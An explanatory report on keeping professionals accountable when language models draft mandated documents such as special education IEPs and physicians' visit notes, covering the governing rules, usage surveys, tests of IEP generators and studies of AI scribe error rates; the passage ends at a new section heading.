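# Keeping Professionals Accountable When AI Drafts Decisions the Law Requires of Them

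## What a mandated decision is and who answers for it

Federal law in the United States requires a written plan, called an individualized education program or IEP, for every child who qualifies for special education. NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* describes how Mary Acebu, who has taught special education for ten years at a middle school in Bay Point, California, uses AI to draft the goals in those plans. She used to spend about 45 minutes on three or four goals for one student, searching a thick binder for the matching state standards. Now she uses chatbots that she customized on a district-vetted tool and loaded with state standards and assessments, and she checks everything. When parents ask why a goal is in the plan, Acebu and the rest of the child's IEP team have to answer.

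A mandated decision is a judgment that a law or professional rule requires, in a set form, from a named or licensed person or body. An IEP is a mandated decision, and a poor one can put a school district in breach of the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the federal law on special education. Acebu's chatbots also make worksheets, which are not mandated decisions because no statute dictates who must write them, so a poor worksheet is mainly a teaching problem.

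An AI draft is text written wholly or largely by a language model and intended to become the official document after human review. The signer is the person whose signature or approval makes the draft legally effective and who answers for it. Delegated drafting is much older than AI. Law clerks write opinions for judges, junior lawyers write briefs for partners, and scribes write up visits for physicians. Who adopts the text has generally mattered much more in law than who typed it.

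The other mandated decisions relevant here come from medicine and the courts. A physician signs a note that records the examination's findings and the next steps, and other clinicians and insurers act on it. Physicians also sign decisions for health insurers in utilization review, where the insurer decides whether care is medically necessary and whether to pay for it. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, federal rules require a physician or other suitable health professional to review a denial made on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

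In federal civil cases, a lawyer must sign each court filing. By signing, the lawyer certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A judge's order binds the parties because a judge made it, no matter who drafted it.

### Why the law names a person

Before Congress passed the forerunner of the IDEA in 1975, schools excluded some disabled children entirely and put many others in programs that taught them little, Bateman writes in *An Algorithm Can't Know a Child*. Congress responded by requiring a plan for each child from a team that includes the child's parents and teachers, who know the case. Acebu told NPR that a teacher has to know closely how each student learns before setting goals, because no two students are the same.

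Knowledge of the case is a weaker reason in some of the other settings. The physician who signs a visit note has examined the patient, but an insurer's physician usually works from records without having met the patient. A judge is supposed to know only what the parties have put before the court.

The named person also has a duty to whoever the decision affects. A physician owes the patient competent care, and a lawyer owes loyalty to the client and candor to the court. A school district owes an eligible child an appropriate education, and its staff carry out that duty.

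People can also question the signer. Parents who dispute an IEP can take the district to a hearing and have the teacher testify. Opposing lawyers can question a physician under oath, and a judge can order a lawyer to account for a filing. Nobody cross-examines a judge about a ruling; written reasons and the right of appeal hold judges accountable instead. A language model will also explain a draft on request, but it generates the explanation the same way it generated the draft, and the explanation may not match what led to the draft.

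The threat of punishment also gives a model no reason to be careful, because it has no license to lose and no money to pay. Professional bodies have continued to hold professionals responsible as AI has spread. The American Medical Association's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI that supports care from the practice of medicine. *AI And Writing IEPs*, from the Wisconsin school administrators' association (AWSA), tells educators to keep full responsibility, decision-making authority and authorship when they use AI on a student's individualized education program. These statements establish who is responsible, but not how much reading and checking a signer must do to count as the author.

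### Four consequences, and who bears them

"Accountable" has several meanings, and people arguing about AI drafts often misunderstand each other because one is using it to mean that a professional can be sued and another that the professional should apologize.

The mildest consequence is having to explain the decision to a parent, a patient, a supervisor or a court. It requires no finding of fault, and of the consequences it most directly tests whether the signer understood the document.

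Paying damages means compensating someone the decision harmed. A patient may sue a physician for malpractice and a client may sue a lawyer, though an employer or malpractice insurer often pays the damages. Judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts.

A licensing body, or for lawyers usually a court, can reprimand the professional, suspend them or end their right to practice, and an employer cannot take a suspension or the loss of a license in their place.

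The decision itself can also be overturned. A hearing officer can order a school to rewrite an IEP, and an appeal can reverse an insurer's denial or a court's order. This may happen even when the signer is not to blame, and people who had no part in the drafting often bear the consequences.

Perry Zirkel, an emeritus professor of education and law at Lehigh University, summarized a recent case, *Wilkes v. Canyons School*, in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026), a publication for special education teachers. The parents of a boy with autism claimed that his Utah school district had failed him as far back as third grade. The district answered that the law's two-year time limit barred the older part of the claim. To get around the limit, the parents' side relied on court cases that an AI had made up. On May 14, 2026, the federal court sided with the district on the time limit.

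The court also held a hearing at which the parents' side had to show why the court should not impose a sanction, meaning a penalty within the case. It then ordered the parents' lawyer to pay the school district $7,000 toward the legal expenses that the false citations had caused. None of that money compensated the boy, and his family lost the older years of its claim. Real precedents might not have saved that part of the case, but the parents lost the chance to test this argument with them. Zirkel reports no action against the lawyer's license.

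### How a language model writes a draft, and how it errs

A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the document is done. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. A drafting product for teachers, physicians or lawyers gives the model a template and material about the case, such as last year's IEP, a recording of the visit or the results of a case law search.

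That material is normally the model's only information about the particular child, patient or dispute. The rest of the draft comes from patterns in other documents, which leads to three kinds of error.

One kind of error is invention, usually called hallucination, in which the model states false content as fact. Because legal briefs contain citations and medical notes contain symptoms, a model that lacks a real one may make up a plausible one. The cases in *Wilkes* were invented in this way. Education Week (2025) reported that AI apps in schools sometimes fabricate research studies or misstate their findings. Products that look up real documents before writing can reduce invention but not eliminate it, because a model can still misdescribe a genuine source.

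Omissions are harder to see than false statements. Suppose a patient mentions at the end of a visit that she has stopped taking her blood thinner, and the draft note leaves it out. Every sentence in the note may be true, so the physician will notice the gap only by remembering the conversation or going back to the recording.

A draft can also be so generic that it would fit almost anyone. In an IEP this is a legal defect, since the IDEA requires a plan for the individual child. Ariana Aboulafia, who leads disability rights work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told NPR she worries that models built on pattern recognition are to some extent "inherently incompatible with a process that legally requires individualization." That seems too strong a claim about the technology, because a teacher who supplies detailed observations of a child can get back a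 goal that reflects them.

According to K-12 Dive's summary of a CDT paper, a plan that an AI tool builds from little information about the student, and that no teacher significantly reviews and edits, would probably fail the IDEA's requirements. In Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs*, Zirkel compared AI with the IEP software that schools already use, which also saves time and can also fail to accommodate a student's needs. Fact-checking offers little protection against such plans, because a generic goal may contain no false statements.

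The reader determines whether any of these errors survives into the signed document. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experimenters have observed it in experts as well as novices. Its two forms are following the machine's errors and missing what the machine left out.

### How many professionals use AI

The best figures on special education come from the CDT's own survey, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). It found that 57% of licensed special education teachers used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in the 2024-25 school year, up from 39% a year earlier. (A 504 plan sets out accommodations for a student with a disability under a different federal law, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act.) Around three in ten used it to find trends in a student's progress, and similar shares to summarize plans or choose accommodations.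 The share who used it to write a whole plan rose from 8% to 15%.

The samples were small, with 378 of these teachers in the earlier year and 275 in the later one, but chance alone would not easily explain a rise of 18 points. The change in wording is a bigger worry. The earlier survey asked about "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform," while the later one asked about AI in general and added 504 plans for part of the sample. Results were similar whether or not the question mentioned 504 plans, so that addition probably contributed little to the rise, though the broader term may have contributed more.

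The 15% figure also does not show whether teachers reviewed what the AI wrote. NPR described these teachers as relying entirely on AI to develop IEPs, but the survey item was about using AI to write a plan in full. A teacher could do that and then check every line, or could sign the plan unread.

Newer surveys cover teachers as a whole. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reported Gallup's finding that 59% of K-12 educators used AI tools last year. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, found that educators' use had held steady over the past year. Neither finding shows whether the use of AI to draft IEPs has also leveled off, and it may not have, since special education teachers have a lot of legally required paperwork that most of their colleagues do not.

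Physicians have adopted AI faster. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 physicians in January and February and found that 72% used AI in at least one way in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% covers "awareness or use" and includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Fewer physicians used AI for the documents they sign. Thirty percent used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes.

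Use has kept growing since then. By late summer, more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work, according to a report from Doximity, an online network for physicians, covered in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026). In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) described a survey in which use had surged during the year and many physicians were using AI to make clinical decisions, despite doubts about its accuracy. Both surveys cover physicians in general, so they are a poor guide to how often an insurer's reviewer signs a denial drafted by AI.

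Among lawyers, the highest figure for AI use is 83%, reported in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) from a survey of more than 700 respondents published in June. Frequency of use may be more informative. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of attorneys at law firms use AI at least weekly, and that the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Creating documents was among the top four uses. But most firms still had no formal AI policy or training program, according to a survey of over 1,300 legal professionals reported in LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). The survey was conducted by 8am, a legal software company with an interest in the result.

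Judges are more cautious. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. Just over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, so those most interested in AI or most opposed to it may be overrepresented. Only six appeals judges took part. About a quarter of respondents had no official policy on AI in their chambers, where law clerks and other staff may be using it on work that goes out under the judge's name.

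## What AI may draft in a special education plan

Federal regulations give the main decisions about an IEP to groups that include the child's parents, so a teacher who lets a chatbot settle something in the plan may be giving away a decision that was not the teacher's alone to make. *Definition of individualized education program*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists the members of the IEP team. They are the parents, one of the child's special education teachers, a regular education teacher if the child is or may be in regular classes, a district representative who knows what resources are available, and someone who can interpret what the evaluation results mean for teaching. The child takes part when appropriate.

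### From evaluation to notice

Under the eCFR's *Initial evaluations*, a district must carry out a full and individual evaluation before it first provides special education to a child. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires trained and knowledgeable staff to give the tests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also forbids relying on a single measure to decide whether a child has a disability or what program would suit the child. A language model could summarize years of school records for the psychologist or put test scores into plain sentences.

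Ohio would let AI do more. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Ohio's AI in Education Strategy*, last modified in December 2025, suggests AI support for the part of the evaluation report that covers a child's educational needs and the implications for instruction. This is risky because federal rules require someone on the IEP team to be able to work out what scores mean for teaching. Psychologists still make the decision if they reach the conclusions themselves and have AI write them up, but not if they paste in the scores and ask AI for the implications.

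Next, a group of qualified professionals and the parent decide whether the child is eligible. The eCFR's *Determination of eligibility* requires them to draw on a variety of sources, including tests, the parent's input and teachers' recommendations. They cannot find a child eligible if the deciding factor is poor teaching in reading or math, or limited English. AI can sort the evidence under headings, but the documents may lack the facts needed to tell whether a boy reads badly because of a disability or because he had a string of substitute teachers in second grade.

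When a child is suspected of having a specific learning disability, the category that covers dyslexia, the eCFR's *Specific documentation for the eligibility determination* also requires every member of the group to certify in writing whether the report reflects that member's conclusion. Anyone who disagrees must submit a separate statement. Members can certify this honestly only if they have reached their own conclusions, and a fluent AI draft makes it tempting to adopt the report's conclusion instead. A group could guard against that by having each member write down a view, even a single sentence, before anyone opens the draft. AI could still write up the report and help a dissenter word the separate statement.

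Once a child qualifies, the IEP team describes the child's present levels of achievement and functioning. The eCFR's *Development, review, and revision of IEP* requires the team to consider the child's strengths and needs, the parents' concerns and the latest evaluation. Ohio's list of AI uses includes merging several team members' statements into one description. This saves work, but the statements may conflict. If a mother writes that her son melts down over homework every night and his math teacher writes that he is coping well, a merged paragraph may mention only "some difficulty with homework," and the team may not notice a disagreement it should discuss. Attaching the original statements would prevent that.

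A team member, such as a teacher, can miss a meeting about their own subject if the parent consents in writing, the district agrees, and the member sends written input beforehand. If a chatbot writes that input from little more than the student's grades, the team meets without the teacher's own assessment of the student.

AI is best suited to drafting the annual goals. Each goal has to be measurable, and much of the work is in wording it. The team still has to decide which needs deserve a goal and how much progress to expect.

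The plan must then set out the child's services, with their start date, frequency, location and duration, and the services must be based on peer-reviewed research as far as practicable. A model can suggest options, but it has no basis for choosing 60 minutes of speech therapy over 30 unless someone supplies one, and a study it cites may not exist. It can more safely check the finished plan against the list of required contents, because that work is tedious for people and a false alarm takes only a minute to dismiss.

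The eCFR's *Least Restrictive Environment (LRE)* gives the choice of placement to a group of people who know the child, the evaluation data and the placement options. The U.S. Department of Education emphasizes that parents must be members of any such group. The placement must be based on the IEP, and a district may remove a child from regular classes only if the child could not be educated satisfactorily there even with extra aids and services. A draft written before the meeting should not present any placement as settled. After the group has decided, AI could write the IEP's required explanation for any time the child spends apart from nondisabled classmates.

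The last document is a notice to the parents. The eCFR's *Prior notice by the public agency; content of notice* requires the district to explain what it proposes or refuses to do and why, which records it relied on, and which other options the team considered and rejected. The notice must use plain language and, where feasible, the parents' native language. AI can help simplify and translate it, as long as someone fluent checks the result.

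The rejected options need more care, because a model asked to fill in that part will supply plausible options and reasons whether or not the team discussed them. If the team did not, the notice becomes a false record of the meeting. Whoever drafts the notice should work from the meeting notes and delete anything that is not in them. The timing of the notice also matters. When a commenter asked for it to go out before the IEP meeting, the Department of Education replied in the Federal Register (2006) that early notice could suggest the district had reached its proposal improperly, without the parents' input.

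### The progress a plan must aim for

The standard for the finished plan comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District RE-1* (2017). Endrew was a boy with autism in Colorado whose IEPs repeated largely the same goals each year. When the district offered another similar plan for fifth grade, his parents moved him to a private school, where his behavior improved within months. They asked the district to pay the tuition. The lower courts ruled against them, and the appeals court reasoned that a plan had to offer only slightly more than a trivial benefit.

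The justices unanimously rejected that test. A school must offer a plan "reasonably calculated" to enable "progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances." For a child in regular classes, this typically means passing and moving up a grade each year. For a child who cannot reasonably do that, the goals may differ but must still be ambitious for that child. Judges require the plan to be reasonable, but it need not be ideal.

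People wrote Endrew's repetitive goals, but a chatbot given last year's IEP and asked for this year's could easily repeat the pattern.

Under the opinion, courts defer to schools because school officials apply expertise and exercise judgment, and in return a court may expect "a cogent and responsive explanation" of their decisions. Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that "an IEP is not a form document." A district whose witnesses could explain an AI-drafted goal only by pointing to the software would have a weak claim to deference.

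### Bringing a complete draft to the meeting

A district violates the IDEA's procedures if it decides on a child's plan before hearing from the parents, which lawyers call predetermination. In *Zachary Deal v. Hamilton Bd. of Ed* (2004), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a Tennessee district's unofficial policy of refusing one-on-one applied behavioral analysis, an intensive therapy for autism. Zachary's parents were paying for the therapy themselves, and district staff admitted that his performance impressed them. The parents attended the IEP meetings and argued for the therapy, and the trial judge thought that was enough participation. The appeals court disagreed because nothing the parents said and no data they produced could have changed the outcome. It held that the district had denied them meaningful participation and therefore denied Zachary an appropriate education.

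The court allowed staff to form opinions and write reports beforehand, as long as they come to the meeting with what an earlier decision called "suggestions and open minds, not a required course of action." In the Federal Register (2006), the Department of Education did not encourage districts to write a draft IEP before the meeting, particularly if the draft would inhibit a full discussion. A district that writes one should give the parents a copy in advance and make clear at the start of the meeting that its proposals are preliminary. The district must not complete the final IEP before the meeting begins.

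A complete AI draft does not break the rule if the staff are willing to change it. Suppose a father says that his daughter stopped making progress with the reading program in the draft and asks for a different one. If the team considers his request and is ready to rewrite the page, the draft was a suggestion. If the teacher replies that the plan is already in the system, the district has a problem under the rule, and it would have the same problem if the teacher had written the plan by hand.

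In practice, AI drafts still carry a greater risk than drafts teachers write themselves. A teacher short of time may leave services and placement blank until the meeting, while an AI tool can fill in every box within seconds, including those the whole group should decide. Parents who receive a polished, complete draft may conclude that nothing is left to discuss. But fast drafting could also make meetings more open if schools used it to revise plans during the meeting, because people have less reason to defend a draft they can quickly replace than one they spent an evening writing.

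Prompts could also become evidence. In *Spielberg v. Henrico County*, which the Sixth Circuit called the leading case on predetermination, letters written before the IEP meeting showed that a district had chosen a new placement and then developed a plan to support it. If someone asked an AI for an IEP that justifies a separate classroom, the saved prompt would show much the same thing.

The tool's settings could also cause trouble. Hamilton County seemed to suggest at oral argument that it could use one autism program exclusively because it had invested in it. The court answered that a district may consider cost but must first fully consider each child's needs. A district that set its generator to propose only services it already offers would be in a similar position, and its teachers might not notice that the drafts left anything out.

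### Tests of two IEP generators

Students at Georgetown University tested the online demos of two products, MagicSchool and Playground IEP, for the Foo Law Lab's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025). An educator types a description of a student, and the product returns a full plan almost within seconds.

The testers entered the same descriptions many times and never got the same plan twice. Some variation is harmless, since two good teachers would also write different plans for one child, but some of these differences affected what the child would receive. For a 10-year-old Jewish student with ADHD, one plan from Playground included a quiet space for prayer and the right to observe religious holidays without academic penalty. Another had no section on religious needs and instead included a monthly discussion group where the student would explore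 Jewish traditions to build social skills. A teacher who ran the tool once would see only one of these plans.

The testers also changed one detail at a time. When they gave MagicSchool descriptions of a student with autism that differed only in gender, its plan for the boy listed strengths in technology and science. Its plan for the girl did not point her toward those subjects, though neither description mentioned a favorite subject. In social science, Playground gave a girl a goal about the contributions of women in history and a nonbinary student one about underrepresented groups, but it gave a boy no goal tied to gender. A teacher could read any one of these plans without noticing anything odd, because the pattern appears only when someone compares plans for different students. A district or vendor can do that more easily than a teacher with one child's draft.

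Both products filled gaps with guesses. MagicSchool's plans for students with autism included sensory problems, social communication issues and difficulty with transitions that nobody had entered. Playground's demo filled in fifth grade and "Self Regulation" when the grade and topic were missing, and it named an unnamed 16-year-old Jordan. A teacher would spot a wrong name at once, but might well miss an invented sensory problem, because many autistic children have one.

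The vast majority of the plans also defined success as performing a skill correctly 80% of the time. That is too much to ask of some children and too little to ask of others. It also makes no sense for some skills, such as crossing the street, which a child hasn't learned if they do it safely only four times out of five. Critics have long made the same complaint about plans that people write.

The Foo Law Lab concludes that language models are unfit for tailoring care to students with special needs, but its evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The testers used demos and short descriptions of made-up students, and they found a note that Playground could run on ChatGPT or on Llama 2, a model from 2023. Current models follow detailed instructions much better, but their output is still likely to include guesses and stereotypes when the description lacks detail. The lab more usefully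 suggests having these products generate bulleted outlines instead of prose, so that a qualified person has to think through and expand each point.

### Comparisons with teachers' own goals

AI looks better in studies where teachers worked with the chatbot. *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) describes two. In one, Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida and Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia asked experienced special educators to rate IEP goals, some written by teachers alone and some by teachers with help from ChatGPT, and found no statistical difference in the ratings. In the other, a 2024 study from the University of North Carolina, reviewers preferred goals written by teachers who had received advice on using ChatGPT to those written by a control group with no training.

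A finding of no difference does not prove that the goals were equally good, because a small study can miss a real difference. The raters in the first study also considered factors such as whether teachers in various classes could adapt and use a goal. That is useful, but a goal that works in many classrooms can still be wrong for a particular child, and a rater who has never met the child has little way to tell. The North Carolina result may be due as much to the training as to the chatbot. Both studies scored the goals themselves, while the standard in *Endrew F.* concerns the progress a plan enables.

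Even so, they give some reason to think that a teacher who uses ChatGPT carefully won't necessarily write worse goals. The Georgetown tests show what can go wrong when nobody adds knowledge of the child.

### A generic goal, rewritten

Elena is a hypothetical seventh grader with dyslexia. Given only her grade and diagnosis, a chatbot might propose that by her next annual review she will read grade-level passages and answer comprehension questions with 80% accuracy in four out of five trials. The goal is measurable and would pass a quick check.

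Her teacher has better information. Elena answers 5 of 10 questions correctly when she reads a passage herself and 9 of 10 when someone reads it to her, so she understands the material. If her teachers allowed an audio version, she could meet the chatbot's goal in the first week without reading any better. Her trouble is with reading long words. From a list of 30 unfamiliar words of three or more syllables, she now reads 11 correctly, up from 7 before eight weeks of small-group lessons.

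The teacher therefore proposes a different goal. By Elena's next annual review, she will correctly read at least 27 of 30 unfamiliar words on three checks in a row, with each word having three or more syllables and coming from seventh-grade science and social studies texts. The teacher based the target on Elena's own record. Elena gained four words in eight weeks, and at that rate she would add 16 words to her 11 in the 32 teaching weeks before the review. The team might choose a lower target if it expects her progress to slow, or a higher one if it adds lessons. It should also discuss audio textbooks, so that she can keep up in science in the meantime.

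A chatbot could have worded the second goal just as well if the teacher had typed in those figures. But somebody had to think of reading the passage aloud to Elena, or the team would have spent a year on the wrong skill.

### Workload, privacy and telling parents

That kind of testing takes time, and the best argument for AI drafting is that special education teachers have so little of it. They work about 10 hours a week outside the school day, largely on paperwork and case management, according to research by Elizabeth Bettini of Boston University that Blad reports. Many schools set aside no time for writing IEPs. Some teachers also tell researchers that their training did not prepare them to write one on their own.

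Teachers' plans were often not very individualized before AI either. IEP software has long offered drop-down menus of ready-made goals. Coleman is reviewing 1,100 plans written before consumer chatbots were available, and she can often tell that one teacher wrote a cluster of them because the language and objectives repeat.

In the CDT survey, 64% of 336 parents of children with an IEP or 504 plan thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI in "developing or informing" these plans. That phrase could cover anything from summarizing test data to writing the whole document, so the figure is weak evidence that parents would accept a plan written entirely by AI.

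Saving time helps the student only if the teacher spends some of it on the student. Writing a goal also helps a teacher work out what a student needs, and a teacher who skips that work may have little to say when a parent asks about the goal. Bettini recommends remedies that avoid this risk: protecting time for paperwork during the day and having office staff schedule meetings, contact parents and make copies. Schools could do this and still use AI for wording.

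States differ on how far teachers should go in using AI to write these plans. Georgia's January 2025 guidance tells educators not to use AI for high-stakes purposes such as IEPs and warns that parents may see an AI-written goal as disconnected from their child's needs. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce lists initial drafts, annual goals, courses of study, and ideas for instruction and accommodations among the possible uses. It calls AI a starting point, but of these uses it requires "professional validation" only for the ideas for instruction and accommodations. For its list, it cites an Edutopia article, a piece for New Jersey school leaders and a company's web page, none of which is a published study of how well the tools perform. Taken literally, Georgia's position would rule out even a check for missing sections. Ohio's would be safer if it distinguished between using AI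 to word a decision and using AI to make one.

A teacher who enters test results into an unsecured chatbot can violate student privacy law, chiefly the federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act. Removing the child's name may not be enough, because a rare diagnosis, a school and an account of one incident can identify a student. Leaving out these details protects the child's privacy but makes the drafted goals generic again. The sensible solution is to use a tool that the district has vetted and has under contract. Coleman also considers such tools safer, because districts check how the vendor safeguards student information before they sign.

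According to Ohio's guidance, families should know when AI helps with an evaluation report or an IEP. Coleman and Waterfield propose a stricter framework, in which educators would tell parents, students and the rest of the team which content AI generated, and keep a record of the edits that led to the final document.

The federal list of what a notice to parents must cover includes every assessment, record or report that the district used as a basis for its decision. The list has no item on AI, but if an AI analysis of a child's progress data led the district to propose fewer services, a parent could argue that the notice has to mention the analysis.

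Disclosure is most useful before the meeting, while the draft is still open to change. A parent who learns that AI suggested the 80% target can ask why it is 80%, and the teacher can explain the number or change it.

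## What AI may draft for a physician's signature

A group makes the main decisions in an IEP, but a physician often decides and signs alone, so an AI-drafted visit note may have only one reader before it enters the patient's record. Every state's medical practice act reserves the practice of medicine for licensed people. The definitions of that practice differ, but they generally cover diagnosing patients, treating them and prescribing drugs. They usually don't include writing up a visit, so a scribe or software can do it, but the medical judgment in the document must still come from the license holder.

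State medical boards license physicians but have no power over software, so a board responds to a bad AI draft by investigating the physician who signed it. It needs no special rule about AI to do so. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards nationally, reports that failure to keep adequate medical records was the basis for 6% of all disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. A physician who signs an AI note describing an examination that never took place has a false record, just as if the physician had typed it. If a harmful treatment follows, the board can also ask whether the care was substandard.

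### The medical boards' position

The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy is guidance that each state board may adopt or ignore. It makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm, and it recommends more scrutiny as a tool's work comes closer to practicing medicine. Physicians still have a duty to review records that AI creates and make sure the data are accurate.

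The FSMB says a physician who follows an AI's treatment recommendation should be ready to explain why, and that following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. It also says a physician who departs from the recommendation should document the reason, which should generally be that following it would not have met the standard of care. That limit on reasons seems too strict. More than one treatment can meet the standard of care, and a physician may choose one the AI did not recommend because the patient dreads needles.

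The 2024 policy still appears in the FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium*, but the federation has since turned some of its attention to employers and insurers. In May 2026 it approved a report on outside influence over physicians' decisions. According to *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the report extends accountability to organizations that set productivity targets or run utilization review, and it counts time limits that prevent adequate care as evidence of improper interference. A clinic that scheduled visits too tightly for anyone to read the AI's notes might fit that description.

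The FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a workgroup that will draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI, with particular emphasis on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. The workgroup's report is due in April 2027, according to an FSMB lawyer's slides, BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). The slides also describe a review of public minutes from 63 boards, which found that 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023. Most were still only learning about the subject.

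In August 2026, Washington State's medical commission was considering a policy that would go further, making physicians fully responsible for any harm from an AI tool, even if the tool failed or their employer required its use. The American Medical Association supported a companion statement that AI cannot hold a medical license, but objected to giving physicians full responsibility. It argued that physicians who must answer for flaws they had no way to know about will use AI as little as possible, and that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to know a tool's risks and prevent harm.

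The AMA's objection is strongest for tools that read scans or predict disease, where a physician may have no practical way to detect a faulty algorithm. It is weaker for a visit note, because the physician was in the room and can compare most of the draft with what happened. Holding the physician responsible for the note's contents is therefore fairer.

### Visit notes

An ambient scribe is software that records a visit, transcribes it and has a language model write the note. For hospitals that take part in Medicare, the eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021) requires the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service to authenticate each entry in the record. In practice, that means signing it by hand or electronically.

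The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services explained the requirement to hospital inspectors in its *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals* (2009). Authors must take a specific action to verify that an entry is accurate and that it is theirs or their responsibility. They cannot authenticate an entry they cannot see, and failing to object by a deadline does not count as approval. A hospital therefore could not have its scribe software file every note automatically after 48 hours. But the inspectors' checklist covers signatures, dates and security features, which do not show whether the physician read the note before signing it.

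Medicare's payment rules use a looser phrase, under which the physician's signature affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided" and a scribe does not have to sign (CMS, *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements*, 2024). If a reviewer questions a signature, the physician can submit a statement that the entry is "true, accurate and complete" to the best of their knowledge. In the sample wording, the physician also acknowledges possible liability for falsifying, omitting or concealing a material fact. A physician who had only skimmed the note could not honestly sign that statement, but reviewers never request one for most notes.

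The more often AI drafts are wrong, the more a physician's review has to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others. AI models flagged possible errors, and a panel of other AI reviewers rejected any they reasonably could. At least one flagged error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes.

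Some of the surviving errors could change a patient's care. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording did not pick up the patient's answer about allergies, and the note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note halved a dose of paracetamol. Two products wrote up telephone consultations as if the clinician had physically examined the patient.

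The products worked without patient records, so some of their invented names and dates might not occur in a clinic where the software has the patient's file. Without those two classes of error, the rate falls to 24.8%. The result also depended heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a more lenient instruction for a sample of the notes, it accepted 79% of the proposed errors, up from 9.3%. Two physicians who checked separate samples agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones they saw to be real. Either the one-in-three figure is too low, or physicians readily agree with error reports they are shown.

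*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 356 drafts that physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated from their own visits in the summer of 2024. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a physician who saw 20 patients a day would get about one such draft daily. The physicians were volunteers and early adopters, and they may have missed some omissions because they rated the drafts from memory.

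The scribe's vendor also measured how much physicians edited the drafts, but a hospital cannot identify careful readers from edit counts alone. Physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged, but they may still have read those notes carefully. Two-thirds of the drafts that physicians rated had no reported problem, so many notes needed no correction. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, and much of that range may reflect taste in prose.

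Feedback buttons are not much better at catching errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) found that physicians left written comments on fewer than 1% of 50,123 visits, and only 55 of 470 physicians commented at all. Both of the other studies found errors in a far larger share of notes, so a hospital should not take a lack of complaints as evidence that its notes are accurate.

Physicians make mistakes in their own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same encounters. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, and the AI versions scored higher for thoroughness and slightly lower for accuracy. Fox and colleagues also cite a larger comparison of eleven products, which rated the AI notes below human notes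 on every measure. The evidence does not settle which notes are better overall. But a physician who writes a note knows which parts were uncertain, while an AI draft may state guesses as confidently as facts.

Some scribe errors are easy to spot. Dutch cardiologists reported in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that their AI scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun." It would be easier to overlook another error, in which the scribe added advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient described their cancer history. The clinic still cut documentation time by about 30% per visit, and the cardiologists found they made more eye contact once they stopped typing.

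A physician cannot catch every error in a drafted note from memory, however attentive they are. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. The products carried 11 and 12 of them into the note. Of the 10 mistakes that misreported the patient's words, they carried over 8 and 10. A physician who does not speak the patient's language would have heard the same wrong version, so the note would match their memory of the visit.

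### Orders and treatment plans

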